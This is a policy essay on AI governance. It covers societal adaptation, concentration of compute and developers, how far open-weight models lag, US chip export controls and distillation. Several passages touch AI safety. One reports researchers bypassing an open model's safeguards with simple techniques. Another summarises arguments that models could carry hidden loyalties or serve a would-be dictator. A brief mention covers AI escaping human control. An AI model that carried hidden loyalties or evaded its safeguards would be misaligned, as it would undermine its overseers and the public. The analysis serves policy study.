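In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions often keep an individual's misjudgement from doing harm. A chemist who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little damage, because later trials test for side effects. Armstrong thinks this protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. Much of the argument for adaptation is that societies should build this protection where it is missing.

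### Adaptation buffers and resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at any model that reaches a fixed level of capability. A government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on the few developers with enormous data centres. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make a virus, and such models get cheaper every year.

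Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. AI controls would have to spread in the same way, becoming more intrusive as they became less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, concedes that limits on computing would probably fail if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

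Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues call much the same interval the "critical period". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability, which Toner supports for limited periods, or by forecasting the capability earlier. For example, a developer can run trials to measure how much its model helps people with weapons-related biological tasks.

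Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what to do in that time. They take the spread of a capability as given and look for places to break the chain of events that leads from its use to lasting damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, there are three:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers.
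- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, through backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

A society has to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the word more broadly, for a system's capacity to withstand harm as well as adapt to it. They made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

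Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

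This view leaves room for overseeing AI. It holds that nobody can permanently control who has a capability, but that somebody still has to find out what frontier models can do, punish misuse and repair the harm. Adaptation can be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

### What a defender does with the time

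Suppose a developer finds in January that its newest model can break into water utilities' control systems, and expects downloadable models to match it by autumn. Outside testers confirm the result. The developer privately tells the government and the companies that make the control software, because a public announcement would also show attackers where to look.

The software companies get early access to the model, use it to search their own code for flaws, and write fixes. Installing the fixes takes longer, because a utility cannot shut down its pumps whenever it likes and a small one may have no security staff. The government sends people to help. Engineers disconnect equipment that is too old to fix. Over the summer the utilities practise running pumps by hand and restoring their computers from backups, since some attacks will probably succeed anyway.

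To prepare for biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses. Companies could start screening orders within months, but developing a new kind of vaccine can take years. If openly available models trail the most advanced ones by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, these preparations have to begin before the dangerous capability appears.

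Who gets the stronger model early also matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a case in which restricting access hurts defenders more than attackers. If a well-funded attacker can find a substitute for a restricted model after three months and a rural hospital needs twelve, the attacker has the capability for nine months before the hospital does. Giving defenders access first can reverse this advantage, but only if access reaches the defenders who need it and they can act in time. The group that received Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, included no foreign hospitals or utilities.

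### Harms that societies cannot absorb

A city can recover from a few days without power, but deaths from an engineered virus cannot be reversed. Defenders may also lose even if they have the better model. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that publishing the weights of any model that can create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

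Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene when an attacker tries to acquire these, whether or not the attacker used AI. Checks by DNA suppliers are still a form of containment, applied to DNA instead of models, and one supplier that skips them could undermine it. But DNA should be easier to control than a model's weights, because a supplier has to make and ship it, while anyone can copy weights.

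Toner accepts that adaptation could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about the world's chances. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the most dangerous capabilities, possibly including moratoriums on some research.

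Most advocates of adaptation accept some containment, and the dispute is largely about how much and for how long. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which she would support. Kapoor and Narayanan are warier, accepting that restricting access might help in the short run but asking supporters of strong controls where they would stop, for instance whether they would ban open-weight models or limit researchers' travel. They compare such controls with earlier American restrictions on encryption software, which the government eventually rolled back. Encryption now protects online banking.

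### Who organises adaptation and who pays

The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 with a single order, but preparing thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies takes laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs action from many more people than nonproliferation does, and that the American government is bad at such work because so many bodies can block a decision. This resembles the deadlock Naím describes, and it is a possible difficulty for their view because a state too weak to contain AI may also be too weak to organise adaptation.

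Paying for adaptation is also a problem. A water utility saves money by delaying a security upgrade, but its customers bear much of the harm if it is attacked. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation, but do not say how to divide the cost among them. They also point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

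One reply is that partial adaptation still helps. If half of a country's hospitals fix their software, those hospitals are safer. In Barrett's terms, adaptation is mostly an aggregate effort, whereas containment is a weakest-link problem. The contrast is not perfect, because both computer and biological viruses can spread from the unprotected to everyone else.

Many adaptation measures are worth having even without AI. Disease monitoring helps against natural outbreaks and backup generators help in storms, so a government can fund them without deciding how dangerous AI will become. Toner adds that local governments and start-ups can begin without waiting for an international agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments that neglect resilience will impose harsher controls later, and that a breakthrough that made training cheap would then do more damage.

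These are good reasons to start adapting, but they leave open who will pay for adaptation in countries that cannot afford it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging whether a model is safe to publish partly by the resilience of the society that receives it. A release that Norway could absorb might overwhelm a country with few security engineers and no spare hospital beds. The developer makes one decision for both countries, because a model that anyone in Norway can download will soon be available everywhere.

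## Is power over AI spreading or concentrating?

Advocates of adaptation expect dangerous capabilities to spread widely, while Bremmer and Chesterman describe a few companies making the decisions that matter. The figures partly support both views. A handful of companies own most of the hardware and build the best models, but people almost everywhere use them. Most of the hardware figures are Epoch AI estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and customs records.

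### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest data-centre companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Chips that Google designed provide about three-quarters of its share, or nearly a fifth of the world total, so Nvidia has at least one large rival in chip design.

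AI developers often rent the chips they use from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A cloud company could therefore cut off a frontier developer, although it would lose one of its biggest customers.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

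HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, s₂ the second firm's, and so on. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The table applies the index to the compute five leading developers used in December 2025, based on the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

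| Developer | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

A score of 2,219 is above the American threshold, but five equal firms would score 2,000. The frontier consists of a few firms, none of them dominant. The estimates are rough, and if DeepMind's true figure were at the top of Epoch's range, the index would rise to about 2,450.

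The result also depends on treating the five as the whole market, which leaves out Chinese developers and everyone who uses AI chips for something else. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of it is used to recommend videos and place advertisements. If the five used half of the world's compute, they would contribute only a quarter of 2,219, or about 555 points, to an index of all users. The index is therefore high for frontier development but probably much lower for AI computing in general.

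### Which countries hold them

AI compute is far more concentrated when counted by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Those two shares contribute 5,284 points to the index. The remaining 18 per cent would add at most 324 more, even if a single country held all of it.

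The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of export controls. Epoch could track the chips through customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of the advanced ones.

Customs records are a poor guide to smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, so China's true share may be noticeably higher than 10 per cent, though it would still be far below the American share. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found three in China on a list of more than 60 of the world's largest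 AI data centres, working or under construction.

A chip's location does not determine who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 positions and record separately where firms are headquartered and where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, though its own firms hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor local operations alone give a government control. For the United States, headquarters and operations mostly coincide, and American companies also run data centres abroad, so American law reaches more compute than the 72 per cent suggests.

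### How many companies build frontier models

The number of serious developers depends on the definition. Epoch tracks five, all American. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive companies selling access to closed models. It describes the market for open-weight models as far more crowded, but says users mostly use very few of them. Segal gives 40 notable models for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and three for Europe.

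Cost keeps most others out. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum also covers serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The price of a final training run understates the cost of entry, because a rival would also have to do the research to work out what to run. Research and experiments took most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

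### How many people use them

OpenAI alone has around a billion users. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but that the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on.

Businesses are also moving some of their work to open-weight models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of software company Kong says open-weight use surged over the previous quarter because flagship models cost too much. Mozilla's technology chief says in the same article that a cheaper model can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so he is not neutral, but the price difference is a good reason to switch.

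Using AI does not necessarily give anyone power over it. The billion people who use OpenAI's products can lose access whenever the company or the US government decides to cut them off, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, but a hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep it. How much power spreads therefore depends heavily on how good the downloadable models are.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

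Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December 2026. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

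That gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry also measured the lag from when closed models reached the same level, but used Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. The leading open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

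Part of the difference is timing, because Epoch published its estimate 19 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models may also be worse at hacking than at other things, but the evidence for that is mixed. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model from June 2026, lagged closed models less in hacking than in general ability. Its general abilities matched those of a closed model from December 2025, while its cyber abilities matched those of one from February 2026.

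The choice of test seems to matter at least as much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of tests of GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

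Developers can also tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If that pattern still holds, the three-month figure may understate their lag.

There is also no clear trend in how far open-weight models lag. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo in late 2026. *Open-weight models* records that Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026, while the British institute's estimate for cyber ability fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

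Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the gap in ability grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If progress sped up until the length doubled every two months, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks about 4.6 times as long.

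All of these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could use or test. The leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. If a developer's staff use a model for four months before it goes on sale, an open model that matches it three months after that date arrives seven months after the staff began using it.

Being behind may not matter to an attacker, though, as Toner argued. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, without human input, though Epoch could not repeat this with Chrome. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past Z.ai's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They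 work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the British institute likewise found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models.

### The case that concentration is the greater danger

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI has strong economies of scale. A developer trains a model once, however many customers it serves. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with a billion users spends $1 per user and a firm with ten million spends $100, so the smaller firm has to charge more or accept a worse model. One general model can also write contracts, code and advertisements, which lets its developer spread the cost over many industries. Korinek and Vipra worry that one firm could come to dominate the market. They also worry that a company active at several stages of the supply chain could use its strength at one stage to dominate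 the next, a familiar problem in competition law.

They also saw fierce competition when they wrote, and it has continued. The five developers in the table were fairly evenly matched at the end of 2025. Serving customers is also expensive, and the cost rises with every user, which weakens the comparison with a railway or a water company. In an earlier paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, with intense competition among the models behind them. The prediction of intense competition has held up better so far.

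Concentration could have worse effects than high prices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a country. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991 the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a would-be dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

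Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him rather than the law. A company executive could have engineers train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They think this last danger grows if AI takes over AI research, because a project with a small lead could then pull far ahead.

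The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on, which no public model can yet do. Its premise about access is easier to check. The three-month lag behind public models suggests that no group keeps a capability to itself for long, but outsiders can't measure the lag behind unreleased models, which is the one that matters here.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with coups, have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. The last proposal conflicts with containment. Holding the best models inside one well-guarded project would keep them from terrorists, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Publishing the weights would prevent exclusive access but make the models available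 to terrorists. Sharing access among courts, legislatures, rival companies and allied governments is a compromise, though the weights could leak from each additional holder.

### Overseeing a few builders and many users

AI development is becoming more concentrated while AI use is spreading. This pattern is not unusual for a technology. Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, and hundreds of airlines fly them. Unlike jets, however, AI models can be copied.

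Licensing, pre-release testing and data centre inspections work better when there are few AI developers, because officials know whom to check. But having few developers also makes regulators easier to capture and gives whoever controls the regulators a great deal of power, so the regulators need oversight too. When AI has many users, more of the work falls to the police and the regulators of each field, who can operate in any country but cannot stop a dangerous model from being built.

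Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out access to both open-weight and closed models, so a business that switches to an open model may still run it on their machines. A government could require these cloud companies to check their customers and report suspicious use. Criminals with their own hardware would escape such checks. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

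## Can governments control access to chips and models?

A government that wants to keep powerful AI from a rival can start by restricting sales by the few firms that make advanced chips. The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since tightened, abandoned and loosened parts of the policy, while Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models.

### How a chip export control works

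The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It separates advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

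Companies design chips to stay within export controls. The 2022 US controls covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered China a version of its A100 that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test, which brought that version under the controls.

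A seller needs a licence to export a chip above the threshold. The seller tells the bureau what the chip is, who will receive it and what they will use it for, and several government departments review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to agree. They start without that presumption when the policy is "case-by-case review". A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the technical threshold.

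Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, so licences that covered only goods leaving the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rule meant that after the bureau put two Chinese chip designers on its restricted list in 2023, a factory in any country needed an American licence before delivering chips it made for them.

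Foreign factories comply because they can't easily replace American tools and customers. But the United States also depends on foreign suppliers. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), by former State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk, cites high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and specialty chemicals from Japan, as well as the Taiwanese and Dutch manufacturers. If one of those governments stopped cooperating, Washington would have to choose between leaving a gap in its controls and punishing a supplier that its own AI companies need.

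### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

A Chinese company that could not import chips might still buy them through a subsidiary in another country. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required a licence for chip sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. In 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and to more of the machines that make chips.

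In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. A worldwide requirement would have made it harder to pass chips to China through a third country, but friendly governments would also have needed Washington's permission to build large data centres.

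Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Repealing it took another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, two and a half years after that requirement began.

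The repeal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has detailed rules for exporting chips but no comparable rules for the models that run on them, apart from one-off orders like the one to Anthropic.

### Selling to China again

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

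- The seller could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American users.
- Exports could not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

The first two conditions protect American supply. The laboratory can confirm that a shipment contains H200s, but nobody can test in advance how the buyer will use them.

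The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter of them. If the buyers had received all the approved chips, they would have gained about half as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

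They probably received far fewer. In May the records still listed the chips as approved but not shipped, and Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped sending H200s to China. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the limited sales to Beijing, which had not authorised the imports.

The records give some reason to doubt the quality of the review. All the applications listed the risk of diversion as low. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said two of the companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake, though he did not know whether the bureau had approved sales to them. Nearly a third of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some were added to it only after getting their licences. Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions.

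China has also used its suppliers to win concessions. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later, China announced new curbs on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that both sides suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

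### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also rent chips outside China. It could send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train a model there and download the result. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

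The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this business on 19 November by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would take about two years to match the computing used to train GPT-4. The bureau adds together data centres that operate as one over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

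All advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, now need a licence unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so officials must rely partly on operators' descriptions of what their customers are computing.

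The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although Commerce's own bureau normally does this. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the White House had overruled Commerce. Enforcement has also been slow. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected a site in Singapore that June. The Justice Department then led the criminal investigation, and seventeen months later members of Congress were still asking what had happened.

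### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to persuade suppliers to cooperate as well as compel them. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Prokerala's *India takes leadership role in US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition began with seven members and had 26 signatories a year later. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles through a separate arrangement, so the coalition now has ties to the most important manufacturers outside China.

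Most of Pax Silica's work is about building things. It has a $250 million investment fund and a training programme for factory workers. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) also describes a platform to help valuable AI goods move between members. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in November, ten of the countries signed a declaration in San Francisco that called protecting supply chains a shared endeavour.

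Pax Silica is much weaker than CoCom, the committee Western countries used to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members agreed on lists of banned goods, and any one of them could block an exception. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has ruled out even a joint system for retaliating when another state uses trade to coerce a member. He would rather develop other sources of supply, but that will take years because China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in a review he cites.

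Membership also gives a country little protection from American controls. Singapore was a founding member, but the November rule still listed it as a diversion risk.

### How much computing power China has

The controls partly explain why China has so much less AI compute than the United States, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres. Smuggling narrows the gap by an uncertain amount. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

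Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China without permission. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 1.4 million H100s, though this conversion is rough because newer chips do more with the same power. If it is roughly right, more computing power reached China without permission than the bureau licensed in those six months.

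China's other source of chips is its own factories. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's computing power, so meeting that target would add the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s, about a quarter of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory could keep Huawei from meeting the target.

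### Distillation

A developer with fewer chips can save computing power through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. It still needs chips for this training, but it avoids some of the experiments that the stronger model's makers had to pay for.

At $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), collecting a million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, far less than training a frontier model. The answers travel as ordinary internet traffic, which chip controls do not cover.

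On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies also use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models, but they would have to enforce those terms against companies in China.

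Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

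Each side has a motive for its answer. If distillation explains most of China's progress, American officials can say that the chip controls are working and the problem lies elsewhere. People close to Chinese developers would want to give more credit to their engineers. The best test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, but only the developers have the data to do that. Outsiders could learn something if American companies manage to block distillation, because a developer that depends heavily on it should fall further behind within a few model generations.

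Blocking customers who collect a model's answers for training is difficult because they can look like businesses processing many documents. Governments could require AI companies to verify large customers' identities and share reports of suspicious accounts. Stricter checks would also burden legitimate users. Anthropic had no reliable way to determine even its customers' nationalities when the government ordered it to in June.

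### Open-weight release

No government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so governments have more power before release. China could forbid a Chinese developer to publish weights, and the United States could try to do the same to an American one, though probably not under its existing export rules, which generally exempt published information. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only closed models. The developer and its home government therefore decide whether to release a model, and every other country has to deal with the consequences.

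Many countries welcome these releases. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. They didn't need Alibaba's permission for each use or an American company's servers. Rohozinski argues that whenever Washington tightens chip controls, it strengthens the case for Chinese models that nobody can switch off.

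Rohozinski's argument is a plausible account of what buyers fear, especially after the Fable 5 order. It is a less convincing case against the controls themselves, because Chinese developers also need chips to train the next model. The main evidence for it comes from the spread of cryptocurrency in poorer countries, where people had their own reasons to avoid banks.

### What governments can regulate after release

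After a model's weights are released, a government can still regulate the companies that offer the model to others. Italy did this in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights and run them on their own machines. Removing the app was probably enough to stop most people, who want a chatbot and have no interest in managing a server, but it would not have stopped a determined criminal.

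Governments can usefully regulate hosting because the largest open models need several expensive chips to run. A government can require cloud companies to check their customers, test such a model before offering it, or withdraw a version with a known danger. It can also ask websites that distribute weights to take a model down, which reduces casual use.

Governments can also regulate how organisations use AI. Australia banned DeepSeek's services from federal government devices in February 2025. A banking regulator can require a lender to explain why it refused a loan, whether the lender used a closed model, an open one or a spreadsheet. Such rules are comparatively easy to enforce on banks and hospitals because regulators can locate them, fine them and revoke their licences.

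Courts can hold companies liable even if no regulator has inspected them. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product and sells it can be liable if a defect injures someone. If a medical software firm uses an open-weight model that recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family can sue the firm without finding whoever trained the model.

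Liability gives the firm a reason to test the model first, though the court case comes only after the harm. It does little to deter people who expect never to be identified or who can't pay damages. It is also poorly suited to a catastrophe, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

### Whether controls stop rivals or delay them

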